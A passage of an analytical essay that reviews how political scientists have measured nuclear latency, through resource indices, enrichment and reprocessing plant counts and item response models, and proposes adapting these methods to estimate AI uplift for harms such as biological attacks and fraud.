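# Measuring Latent Capability for AI-Enabled Harm with the Methods of Nuclear Latency Research

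## What nuclear latency is and what an AI counterpart would measure

Nuclear latency is a measure of how quickly a state without nuclear weapons could build one if it chose to. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and about twenty others have at some time run plants that make the fissile material for them. Since the 1980s, political scientists have tried to work out how close states without the bomb were to building one, using checklists of national resources, counts of sensitive plants, statistical models and estimates of the time to a first weapon.

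Artificial intelligence poses a similar problem. Governments and AI developers worry that AI systems will help people carry out biological attacks, break into power companies' networks or run large-scale fraud. Most of the people and groups who could do these things never have, so analysts must infer their ability from their resources, skills and access rather than from a record of past attacks. This kind of ability is called latent capability, and nuclear latency is the best-studied example.

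### How a state gets a nuclear weapon

Every type of nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium weapon requires, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as technically difficult and expensive. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. Researchers refer to enrichment and reprocessing together as ENR.

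Once it has the material, the state must turn it into metal, design a weapon, make the parts and, in most programmes, test the result. It also needs an aircraft or a missile to deliver the weapon, and a missile limits how large and heavy the weapon can be.

The material is usually the hardest part. In the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford cost about $1.58 billion of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, on the figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 percent. Money is a rough guide to difficulty, and Oak Ridge ran three kinds of enrichment plant side by side, a wartime precaution that a later state could skip. But the later record points the same way. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*,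 reproduces a tally by an American government laboratory in which 18 countries took an interest in centrifuge enrichment and 7 ended up with successful production. For reprocessing the figures were 19 and 13. (The tally lumps abandoned programmes in with failed ones, so it overstates the technical failure rate.)

A state that already has fissile material faces different obstacles. South Africa dismantled its six weapons in the 1990s but still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2002, so it had already completed the slowest part of building a weapon. Japan has separated plutonium for decades, and outside observers often say that it could have a weapon in six months to a year. A Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years. Both estimates could be right because, as Sagan explains, the Japanese officials were considering a more demanding project, a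 warhead small enough for a missile, supported by a new reactor and a larger reprocessing plant.

### Self-sufficiency and latency

Sagan's main criticism of earlier research is that it conflated nuclear self-sufficiency with latency. Self-sufficiency is a state's ability to build a weapon eventually with no technical help or material from anyone else, while latency is how soon it could build one, starting from the technology it has now.

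No state has been self-sufficient in building nuclear weapons. Even the United States and the Soviet Union drew on German scientists, scientists from allied countries and, especially in the Soviet case, spies. A measure of self-sufficiency can therefore be badly wrong about how quickly a state could build a weapon. One index based on national industry and expertise rated North Korea as short of full capability in 2001, although it had already separated plutonium and would test a weapon five years later.

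Other researchers define "latency" differently from Sagan. For Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, a state is latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. This is much easier to observe than how quickly a state could build a weapon, but it treats a laboratory and an industrial plant as equivalent. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, include motive in the definition. On their scale, latency is the unintended by-product of peaceful or other military programmes and leaves a state more than two years from a weapon. "Hedging" is the deliberate creation of an option to build a weapon and leaves a state more than six months from one. A "threshold" state has prepared so that it could have a device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. They admit that analysts have no agreed way to define or measure the threshold.

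Motive matters to a government deciding how to respond to a particular country, but it complicates measurement. An analyst can put two states with identical plants in different categories because of how they interpret each state's leaders. Sagan's definition avoids this problem and carries over best to AI.

### How many states could do it?

The number of states counted as having nuclear latency can differ by a factor of two depending on the definition. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, identified latent states by their sensitive nuclear plants, while the political scientists Stephen Meyer and Richard Stoll had earlier used lists of national resources. Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist, implied in 2004 that any civil nuclear programme was enough for a state to qualify.

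| Count by | What made a state "capable" | States |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | An enrichment or reprocessing plant at some time in 1939–2012 | 31 |
| Whitlark and Mehta | A working enrichment or reprocessing capability at some time | 32 |
| Meyer | Ten indicators of industry, resources and expertise, in 1982 | 34 |
| Stoll | Nearly the same indicators, with uranium assumed to be on sale to all, in 1992 | 48 |
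| Barnaby | Any civil nuclear programme, in 2004 | up to 69 |

These numbers also cover different periods. The lowest, 31, is a cumulative count over more than seventy years and includes the ten states that went on to build weapons. Only 22 countries had such plants running in 1987, the peak year. Stoll dropped the requirement for domestic uranium between the counts of 34 and 48, so nobody can tell from the totals alone how much of that decade's rise came from spreading capability and how much from the change in coding rules.

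Another often-repeated figure, 40, comes from a speech by the then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects civil nuclear plants. ElBaradei (2004), in *[V]erification and diplomacy, used in conjunction, can be effective*, cited "some estimates" that 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. He added that "if they have the required fissile material", the world was relying mainly on their good intentions. Getting that material is most of the difficulty of building a bomb.

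Within a day, The Seattle Times' *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004) had dropped the condition, quoting the words on either side of it. Sagan reports that in 2005 Greenpeace cited ElBaradei when it announced that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months, and that in 2007 the Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability". Later writers also misreported a warning from October 2006, when ElBaradei called for new controls to keep another 20 or 30 states from becoming able to make weapons at short notice. RFE/RL's *IAEA Warns Greater Proliferation Controls Needed* (2006) kept the warning conditional, but several later writers presented those 20 or 30 states as if they already had that ability.

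### The same question for AI

Applied to AI, Sagan's question becomes which actors could cause which harms, starting from the money, skill and time they have, and how access to AI changes the answer.

Self-sufficiency is even less use here than in the nuclear case. An AI system is itself a form of outside help, so a measure that asks what an actor could do unaided leaves out the very thing at issue. The useful quantity is the chance that an actor of a given kind succeeds at a given harm if it tries, within a stated budget and a stated time. Call this the accessibility of the harm. It has to be worked out separately for each actor tier, meaning a class of actors with similar money, skill and organisation, such as lone individuals or well-funded states. The effect of AI is then a difference between two such estimates:

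uplift = chance of success with the AI system − chance of success with the tools available before

An analyst can define uplift in time in the same way, as the weeks or months that the system saves.

The claim that a chatbot gives millions of people the know-how for some attack needs the same kind of condition that was lost from ElBaradei's statement about 40 countries. The claim may be true, but it gives little information about accessibility unless it includes what else the attack requires. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. A bottleneck is any step that must succeed and that strength elsewhere cannot replace; the classic example is obtaining fissile material. Some harms may have no comparable bottleneck. A fraudster who writes convincing messages needs no controlled substance,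 so know-how may be most of the capability for that kind of harm.

### Capability, intent and severity

Accessibility measures only capability, which the nuclear record shows can be a poor guide to intent. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan can all make fissile material, but *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) notes that few if any foreign observers believe they have weapons programmes under way. Of the 32 latent states in Whitlark and Mehta's count, 5 never had a weapons programme, 17 had one at some point but never acquired nuclear weapons, and 10 acquired them. Taiwan went back and forth between pursuing nuclear energy and pursuing weapons. Whitlark and Mehta think it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, for outsiders to be sure what a state intends.

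Iran's capability to build nuclear weapons and its pursuit of them have changed separately over time, which a single score for "the Iranian threat" would have obscured. Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), cite official American assessments that Iran halted its weapons programme in late 2003 and has not resumed it. Its ability to enrich uranium grew enormously afterwards. The United States then attacked Iran's nuclear sites twice in less than a year. According to Azodi (2026), in *Dismantle, weaponize, or rebuild*, the strikes severely degraded the enrichment capacity but left the expertise, the industry and the political motives in place.

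Capability and intent affect each other, so separating them is only a convenient simplification. Sagan points out that a government in a hurry will commit more resources and so build a weapon sooner, and that being close to a weapon strengthens the case of those within the state who want one. AI-enabled harms probably follow a similar pattern. If a crime becomes easier, more people will attempt it.

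Severity is a third quantity. Latency researchers could mostly ignore it, because they studied one outcome, the first nuclear weapon. A list of AI-enabled harms might run from the theft of one person's savings to a pandemic. The three quantities combine roughly as follows:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

Ranking harms by accessibility can produce a different order from ranking them by danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year, succeed one time in five and take $1,000 per success, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. Suppose also that someone attempts a certain attack on infrastructure once in ten years, with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. The fraud is twenty times as accessible, measured by the chance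 that an attempt succeeds, but the attack's expected loss is five times as large. A reader who mistook the accessibility ranking for a danger ranking would worry more about the fraud.

### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of the four covers measuring who is capable of what. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and warnings as well as models to copy. That seems true of measurement too, since a method can transfer even if none of the nuclear numbers do. Three differences between the technologies still limit what the methods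 can do.

One difference is in the actors being studied. The world has about 195 states, so a researcher can track each one year by year. AI-enabled harms can also come from individuals and small groups, who publish no industrial statistics and can't all be identified in advance. An analyst therefore has to estimate what a typical member of a tier could do, but the person who eventually causes the harm may be far from typical.

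Unlike enriched uranium, an AI model can be copied. A kilogram of uranium in one country's weapon is not available to another country, but once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel to this. They see more promise in the advanced chips that AI needs, which are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain, although chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium. For a latency measure, copying means that a whole tier's capability can jump in a single day.

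The last difference is how quickly capability changes. States take years to build an enrichment plant, so a yearly record of who has one stays accurate for a while. AI developers release new models every few months. An estimate of what a person acting alone could do with AI help therefore needs a date and the name of the system, much as the estimates for Japan needed a description of the weapon.

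## Choosing indicators: national resources or sensitive plants

Researchers cannot directly observe a country's ability to build a nuclear weapon, so they rely on indicators, which are observable facts that serve as evidence of that ability. In the 1980s they used national statistics, such as whether a country made steel or had run a research reactor. Later researchers counted enrichment and reprocessing plants instead. The choice makes a large difference to the results. For example, one well-known index of national resources put Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001.

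### Meyer's ten requirements

In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), Meyer asked whether a nation that acquires the technical means to make nuclear weapons must eventually make them. To answer that, he needed a measure of capability that did not depend on whether a government wanted the bomb. He started with the resources a simple, low-technology weapons programme would need and looked for signs that each country had them.

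Ordinary statistics cover some of these resources but mostly leave out skilled people, so Meyer used proxies, or indirect indicators, to judge whether a country had enough of them. He assumed that a country had enough nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and enough specialists in explosives and electronics if it manufactured cars, or assembled cars and made radios or television sets.

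The table below follows Sagan's summary of the list. The last column gives a later, shorter version from Jo and Gartzke (2006), *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*.

| Requirement | Meyer's evidence that a country met it | Jo and Gartzke's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mining experience | Some of the labour force works in mining | Dropped |
| Uranium | Known deposits at home | Known deposits, or uranium already produced |
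| Metallurgists | Crude steel production | Crude steel or aluminium production |
| Steel | Crude steel production | Dropped |
| Construction workers | Steel and cement production | Dropped |
| Chemical engineers | Nitric or sulphuric acid production | Same |
| Nitric acid | Acid and nitrogen fertiliser production | Same |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts of generating capacity | The same, or output equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of oil |
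| Nuclear engineers, physicists and chemists | Three years of running a research reactor | Same |
| Explosives and electronics specialists | Car manufacture, or car assembly plus radio or television manufacture | Car manufacture or assembly, plus radio or television manufacture |

This was the evidence behind Meyer's count of 34 capable countries in 1982.

Only two of the ten requirements, uranium and nuclear engineers, are specifically nuclear. The rest are features of a moderately industrialised economy. The electricity threshold, for example, is about a fifth of the output of one large modern reactor.

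The list also contains fewer than ten separate facts. The indicators for metallurgists and steel use the same evidence, so a country always passes both or fails both, and it must also make steel to pass the indicator for construction workers. (Jo and Gartzke describe Meyer's list a little differently, with steel production appearing once and the tenth indicator being coal coking or oil distilling, as a sign that a country could make graphite for a reactor.) This overlap does little harm if a country must pass every item, but it does more when a researcher adds up points, because a single factory can then count for several points.

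The proxies for skilled people are the weakest indicators. A research reactor cannot run without trained staff, so three years of operation is some evidence of expertise. But research reactors can be as small as the one Jamaica operates, and running one that size doesn't teach anybody how to build an enrichment plant.

### From 34 countries to 48

Stoll reached his count of 48 for 1992 by extending Meyer's data and treating uranium as available to every country from 1970 onwards, because he thought anyone could buy it on the world market.

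In 1982, a country with no uranium deposits that had steelworks, chemical plants, a car industry and a research reactor would have counted as capable of building a weapon under Stoll's rule but not under Meyer's.

Stoll had a reasonable point about deposits. The Netherlands enriches uranium on a commercial scale without mining any, so domestic ore is a weak indicator. Jo and Gartzke later compromised by counting a country as having uranium if it had deposits or had already obtained uranium for a reactor.

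After Stoll's change, every country passed the uranium item, so it no longer distinguished between countries. Of the nine items that still did, only the research reactor was nuclear. Even a country with natural uranium is a long way from having fissile material. Sagan objects that Stoll had in effect assumed away the main technical constraints on building a bomb, through a coding rule that readers of the final count would never notice.

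Stoll described each of his criteria as a necessary condition for producing nuclear weapons, but by 1992 North Korea had already made this hard to believe. It failed his criteria for nitric acid, chemical engineers, and explosives and electronics specialists, so it was not on his list. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had discovered that North Korea removed fuel rods containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Either the conditions weren't necessary or the proxies were failing to detect them.

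These counts affected policy arguments. The political scientist Jacques Hymans used Stoll's data to describe a "yawning gap" between the number of countries that could build nuclear weapons and the number that had. He concluded that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were becoming less useful because the technology had spread so widely. Sagan replies that this conclusion depends on how capability is measured. Dozens of countries have steel, acid and a research reactor, so export controls look futile if that is the measure. But far fewer can make fissile material, and controls on the plants needed to make it can still be useful.

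### Jo and Gartzke's seven-point scale

The index Jo and Gartzke used in a 2007 article covers 192 countries up to 2002. They dropped three of Meyer's indicators as "too easily available to be thresholds" and loosened some of the others. They scored each country from 0 to 7, with one point for each remaining requirement it met.

A scale has an advantage over Meyer's approach, which put a country that narrowly missed one requirement in the same group as a country that missed them all. But each item is still scored yes or no, so a country with one small steelworks gets the same point as Japan. Jo and Gartzke considered using quantities but decided against it because they saw no clear way to say how much steel or electricity was enough.

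They also had to decide how to score a country after an industry closes, and they published two versions of the index. In one, the country keeps its point after production stops, since people remember how to do the work, and in the other it loses the point. Neither version can be right for every industry, and the same problem arises with any capability that rests on tacit knowledge, which fades if people stop practising.

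Their index correlates with Meyer's ten-item version at 0.987 and with Stoll's at 0.910, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Dropping three items therefore made almost no difference to the ranking. These correlations show only that the indices agree with each other. All of them rely on much the same industrial statistics, so they would share any mistake those statistics produce. Checking whether they measure the ability to build a bomb requires outside evidence about particular countries.

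Jo and Gartzke had no direct measure of how well scientists around the world understood bomb-making, so they used an even simpler proxy, the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. In any given year this number is the same for every country, and it rises whether or not anyone learns anything. It could also stand for better computers, cheaper machine tools or anything else that changed over the same decades. Sagan calls the measure "devoid of substantive content", which seems fair. Because it only counts years, it cannot support a claim about what caused nuclear knowledge to spread, and Sagan particularly objects to their suggestion that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, might have sped this up.

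### How Trinidad and Tobago outscored North Korea

Sagan went through Jo and Gartzke's data for 2001 and listed the items that certain countries lacked. Their scores follow by subtraction from seven.

| Requirement | North Korea | South Africa | Trinidad and Tobago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Metallurgists | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemical engineers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nitric acid | 0 | 0 | 1 |
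| Electricity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear engineers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explosives and electronics specialists | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **4** | **5** | **5** |

Trinidad and Tobago had no uranium and had never run a research reactor. It still scored the same as South Africa, which had a leftover stock of highly enriched uranium, and higher than North Korea, which had separated plutonium. Egypt, with two research reactors, also scored higher than South Africa.

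The immediate cause is bad proxies. North Korea failed the explosives and electronics indicators because it had no adequate car, radio or television industry, even though it was a major exporter of long-range missiles at the time. The missiles were much better evidence than cars of whether the country had people who understood explosives and electronics. But a researcher who wants one rule for 192 countries needs a statistic that exists for all of them, and the *UN Statistical Yearbook* has no figures on missile engineers.

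North Korea and South Africa also each lost two points on chemistry. As Sagan reads the list, a country that makes neither nitric nor sulphuric acid fails on both chemical engineers and nitric acid, so it loses two points for the same gap. Jo and Gartzke's codebook describes the nitric acid test as fertiliser production alone, which makes the two items separate but still closely related. A zero may also reflect missing data rather than a lack of industry, particularly for a government as secretive as North Korea's.

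Better proxies would have fixed some of this, but not the larger problem that none of the seven items records whether a country has fissile material or a plant to make it. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the maximum score of 7 in 2001. They had research reactors, but no nuclear power plants and no means of producing material for a bomb.

Giving enough weight to uranium and nuclear engineers would move North Korea above Trinidad and Tobago in the index. But Colombia passed every item, so no set of positive weights can put North Korea above it. The data don't include the information that distinguishes the two countries. A statistical model called ν-CLEAR, which the next section covers, estimates from data how much each item should count, but it also depends on having the right items.

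Jo and Gartzke built the index as one variable in a statistical study of more than 8,000 country-years, where a few strange scores may not affect the averages much. Such scores matter more in a ranking, and the index is badly wrong about two of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons.

The resource lists are still useful as a rough measure of self-sufficiency, and Stoll said he had a "wholly indigenous" programme in mind.

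### Counting the plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach followed Sagan's advice and recorded individual plants. Their Nuclear Latency dataset has one row for each enrichment or reprocessing plant in the world from 1939 to 2012. Because each row is a plant and not a country, other researchers can choose their own threshold for latency. They can count any country with a plant, leave out small plants, or include only those running in a particular year.

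They started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor. For each country, they searched trade journals, the IAEA's records and other open sources. A plant needed at least two independent sources to enter the dataset, and most had five or more.

Fuhrmann and Tkach also required evidence of absence, which many datasets do not. They ruled a country out only when at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant. They ruled out 38 of the 69 countries this way, and the other 31 had at least one plant. A blank in the data therefore usually reflects evidence that a country had no plant, rather than missing information.

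Three counting rules affect the totals:

- A plant counts from the start of construction, even if it never operates. One Argentine reprocessing plant, Ezeiza II, has construction dates of 1978 to 1990 and no date for the start of operation.
- Two technologies at one site count as two plants. The wartime site at Oak Ridge appears more than once for this reason, and so does a Siberian complex that switched from one enrichment method to another in the early 1970s.
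- A plant that moves counts again. Iran gained a second entry when it transferred its enrichment work from Tehran to Natanz.

These rules are sensible for a history of nuclear plants, but they make the number of plants a poor measure of how much fissile material a country could produce, as Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge.

The original dataset has 241 plants. In 1987, the peak year, 99 were running. About 40 percent of all the plants were laboratories, 30 percent pilot plants and 30 percent commercial plants. Seven countries (China, France, India, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) built ten or more, and six built only one.

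Twenty-one of the 31 countries built at least one plant covertly, and Fuhrmann and Tkach think that all 21 arguably had weapons programmes. About 60 percent of the plants had some military use.

Foreign help was also common. Of the 31 countries, 27 received it for at least one plant, though only 70 of the plants had it. The true figures are probably higher, because the dataset counts only help that a foreign government approved. It includes Pakistan's transfers to Iran through the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear engineer, but would exclude equipment that a private company sold without its government's approval. These numbers are another reason to distrust the resource lists, since a country's own steel and acid output is weak evidence about a plant if another government supplied the design or the key components.

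Later versions are slightly larger. A public repository copy, *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016), has 253 plants, as does version 1.2, described in *nl_1.2_df*, an R documentation page. In a 2024 talk, *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann put the total at about 250 sites in 33 countries. Anyone who quotes a total should say which version it comes from.

Copying has also introduced mistakes, which could mislead people who use the copies even if the original data are sound. The repository's description calls all 253 plants enrichment plants, but the first row is an Algerian reprocessing laboratory. The R version has a more serious error. Its preparation script, *data-raw/nl_1.2.R*, converts both "yes" and "no" to "no" in the column for regional inspections. Anyone who relied on that column would conclude that Euratom, the European inspection body, had never inspected any of the plants.

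### What a plant count gets wrong

The most obvious gap in the dataset is plants that nobody has found. Fuhrmann and Tkach say that the media have a fairly good record of exposing secret plants, and that any still missing are probably recent ones in countries suspected of wanting weapons, possibly including Iran. Such omissions would be more serious than random ones, because the countries with the most to hide are also those where latency most needs to be measured accurately.

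National statistics are better in this respect, because a steel industry is hard to hide and few governments would want to hide one. An indicator close to the hardest step is more informative, but an actor with bad intentions has more reason to conceal it.

Small plants are the next problem. In their own analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach treat any country with one working plant as latent, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Algeria qualifies through a single laboratory at Ain Oussera, which began operating in 1992. Australia's entries include a small centrifuge laboratory that ran from 1972 to 1983. Yugoslavia had only laboratory-scale plants, which could separate small amounts of plutonium.

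Leaving out every laboratory would cause the opposite error. Israel and North Korea both got weapons material without a commercial plant. In the late 1970s, American officials worried that a laboratory-scale reprocessing plant Italy was selling to Iraq would let Saddam Hussein make nuclear weapons. Nelson and Sprecher used a stricter definition that required large-scale production. Only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands met it, and South Africa did not.

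Governments have sometimes tried to gain politically from even a small plant. In March 1977 a senior Yugoslav commander, General Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would make nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Fuhrmann opens a chapter of his 2024 book, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, with this threat. The threat is good evidence that Yugoslavia wanted other countries to take its nuclear programme seriously, but much weaker evidence that it could have had a bomb soon, since a state making a threat has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

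Fuhrmann's book deals with the size problem by grouping countries according to how much fissile material they could make. Of the 33 countries, 13 got no further than "partial" latency, meaning that they could produce only laboratory gram quantities, according to a review by Sverre Lodgaard of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. Ten reached "full" latency, meaning that they could produce enough for at least one bomb, and another ten built weapons. This grouping is a clear improvement on a single yes-or-no category because it measures how much of the hard step a country could do instead of whether it had tried.

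The initial screen is less of a worry. Fuhrmann and Tkach searched only countries that had a research reactor, so they could have missed a country that went straight to enrichment, which does not require one. They think this is exceedingly unlikely, and the threshold is low enough that many developing countries pass it. But the dataset cannot contain a counterexample, because they did not search countries that failed the screen.

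A count of plants can also miss existing fissile material. A country that closed its last plant but kept its highly enriched uranium would drop off a list of countries with working plants, even though it still had the part of a weapon that is hardest to get. A count can overstate capability too, because a reprocessing plant is of little use without a reactor that makes enough plutonium to separate, and the dataset does not cover reactors.

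Another objection to counting plants, and the best argument for Meyer's approach, is that a plant is evidence of both ability and desire. A government has to decide to build one, and 22 of the 31 countries did so at least partly for military reasons. A rich industrial country that had never wanted an enrichment plant would count as having no latency, though it might be able to build one faster than some of the countries on the list. Meyer wanted to know whether capability leads to weapons, and he could not have answered that with a measure that already included part of the decision to build weapons.

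This objection matters less for Sagan's question, which is how soon a country could have a weapon from where it stands now. A country without a plant would have to spend years building one, whatever its reasons for not having one already. But the objection limits what a plant count can show about the longer term.

### Which indicators would suit AI-enabled harm

An analyst who wants to rank AI-enabled harms has the same choice. The equivalents of steel and acid production would be indicators such as the number of people with a relevant degree, enough computing power, or access to a capable AI system. These are fairly easy to collect and cover whole populations. The equivalent of an enrichment plant would be direct evidence that people in a given actor tier can carry out the hardest step of a particular harm. For a biological attack, this might mean watching people attempt practical laboratory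 work on a harmless substitute, and for an attack on a power company, a trial on a test network.

The nuclear record supports using direct evidence wherever a harm has a real bottleneck. A ranking based on degrees and computing access would probably produce cases like Colombia, with large groups of people who get full marks on every item but cannot get past the bottleneck. People could also use such a ranking to make the argument Hymans made about nuclear technology, that controls are pointless if millions of people are already capable. That conclusion could be badly wrong if most of those people lacked some material or skill that controls can still affect.

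But direct evidence is harder to get for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach could search 69 countries one at a time, while an analyst of AI-enabled harm would have to test a sample of people from each tier. The analyst also has to know which step is hardest. Nuclear researchers knew from decades of experience that it was obtaining fissile material. For a newer kind of harm, the analyst may have to guess, and if AI makes the hardest step much easier, a different step becomes the hardest.

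The broad proxies may be good enough for harms without a bottleneck, which may include some kinds of fraud. The number of people with access to a suitable AI system might be a decent indicator of how many could commit the fraud. Justifying that indicator requires showing that the fraud has no harder step, such as moving the stolen money without getting caught.

Combining the two approaches seems most practical. Fuhrmann and Tkach used an indicator that is easy to check, the research reactor, to decide where to look, then relied on much stronger evidence to decide which countries had a sensitive plant. An AI ranking could similarly use education or computing access to choose which tiers to test first. Counting those indicators in the final score would be a mistake, as would permanently excluding a tier because it did badly on them.

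Education is a particularly risky filter. It is a useful proxy for skill only while people without training can't do the work, and AI systems may change that by supplying advice that once took years of study to acquire. Foreign help had a similar effect on nuclear programmes, which is one reason a country's domestic industry was a poor guide to what it could build. An analyst who screened out everyone without a relevant degree could end up testing only the people whose abilities AI had changed least.

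## Combining indicators into one score

The rule analysts choose for combining indicators can reverse a ranking. They can add the indicators up, take the weakest one, multiply the chances of success at each step, or fit an item response model, which infers a hidden ability from successes and failures on items of differing difficulty.

Suppose two states want a nuclear weapon, and an analyst has estimated each state's chance of completing four broad steps. State A is rich and industrialised but has almost no way of getting fissile material. State B is poorer but already has an enrichment plant. The numbers are invented.

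| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the money | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Recruit the staff | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Obtain fissile material | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Make a working device | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **Sum** | **2.75** | **2.60** |
| **Weakest step** | **0.05** | **0.60** |
| **Product** | **0.036** | **0.173** |

State A ranks first under the sum, but State B ranks first under the other two rules. Under the product, State B's estimated likelihood of ending up with a weapon is nearly five times State A's.

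### Adding

State A scores 0.3 more than State B on each of three steps, and the total of 0.9 outweighs the 0.75 it loses on fissile material. If State A's chance of getting material fell to zero, it would still lead by 2.7 to 2.6, even though it could never build a weapon. Adding the scores treats money and fissile material as interchangeable, so a state with plenty of money can score well with no fissile material at all. The seven-point scale that put Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea was a sum of this kind.

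Weights can help, but the right weight for an indicator depends on which others are in the list. Counting fissile material twice puts State B ahead, 3.4 to 2.8. Adding three more industrial indicators, on each of which State A scores 0.9 and State B scores 0.6, puts State A ahead again, 5.5 to 5.2, even though neither state has changed.

Adding indicators is fine when they can replace each other, as with money from two sponsors or two stocks of the same material.

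### Taking the weakest step, or multiplying

Meyer required a country to meet all ten of his requirements, which is a yes-or-no version of scoring it by its weakest step. Under this rule, strength elsewhere cannot hide a gap, but the other steps have no effect on the score. Suppose State A's chance of getting fissile material rose from 0.05 to 0.3. Its weakest step would still be worse than State B's, 0.3 against 0.6, but its overall chance of success would now be higher, at 22 percent against 17, because all four of State B's steps are mediocre.

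The product is the most useful of these numbers because it is a chance of success, which is how accessibility is defined. It is only correct if each figure is the chance of completing a step given that the actor has completed the earlier ones. Multiplying average figures for a whole actor tier can give a very inaccurate result. If half the members of a tier have a 90 percent chance at each of four steps and the other half have a 10 percent chance, the average at each step is 50 percent and the product is about 6 percent. About 33 percent of the tier would actually succeed, because the people who pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones, who are likely to pass the rest.

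The answer can also depend on how finely the analyst divides the project. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019) describes a study in which Robert Harney and colleagues listed 196 tasks needed to produce a uranium weapon. A state with a 99 percent chance of completing each task would have a 14 percent chance of completing them all. At 95 percent per task, the chance would be about one in 23,000. Those results would be far too pessimistic for a real programme, since engineers who fail at a task usually try again. The figure for each task should therefore be the chance of eventually completing it within the available budget and time.

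Some steps have alternatives. A state can use uranium or plutonium, so the analyst needs the chance that at least one route works. If the chances are 30 and 20 percent and the routes are independent, the combined chance is 44 percent.

### The item response model

Both of the last two rules need a chance of success for each step, and nobody can look those up. What researchers usually have is a table of yes-or-no facts about many actors. An item response model starts from that table. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that an actor gets a "yes" on an item is

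P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the actor's unobserved ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the level of ability at which an actor has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes that level.

Take an actor with ability 1 and an item with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5. The exponent is 1.5, e^1.5 is about 4.48, and the chance of passing is 1/5.48, or 18 percent. An actor with ability 3 would have an 82 percent chance on the same item, so a pass is good evidence of ability. If the discrimination were 0.5, the two chances would be 38 and 62 percent, and a pass on the item, which researchers would call noisy, would be much weaker evidence.

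A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together. An item gets a high difficulty if few actors pass it, and a low discrimination if strong and weak actors pass it about equally often. This is better than picking the weights by hand.

However, the item response score does not solve the bottleneck problem. If all the actors face the same items, the formula implies that their answers affect the ability estimate only through the sum of the discriminations of the items they passed. The score therefore ranks actors by a weighted sum. Difficulty does not affect the ranking, so passing a hard item counts no more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination.

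For the two invented states, a chance of success of at least 0.75 counts as a "yes". State A gets a "yes" on money, staff and making the device, and State B only on fissile material. If the first three items each have a discrimination of 1 and fissile material has 2, State A scores 3 and State B scores 2. Fissile material would need a discrimination above 3 to reverse the order. The model would not assign a value that high just because the step is indispensable, since discrimination depends on how closely an item tracks the other items.

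### ν-CLEAR

Smith and Spaniel (2020) used an item response model in *Introducing ν-CLEAR* to estimate what they call nuclear proficiency. They objected that earlier measures implicitly treated every indicator as equally informative and assumed measurement error did not matter.

Their dataset covers 8,086 country-years, with 16 yes-or-no indicators for each. Seven of them match the items on Jo and Gartzke's scale. The other nine record whether the country had:

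- a heavy-water reactor, or a reactor of another type
- enrichment or reprocessing
- submarines
- a nuclear test
- explored, pursued or possessed nuclear weapons

The enrichment and reprocessing items supply what the older scale lacked, which is evidence about fissile material.

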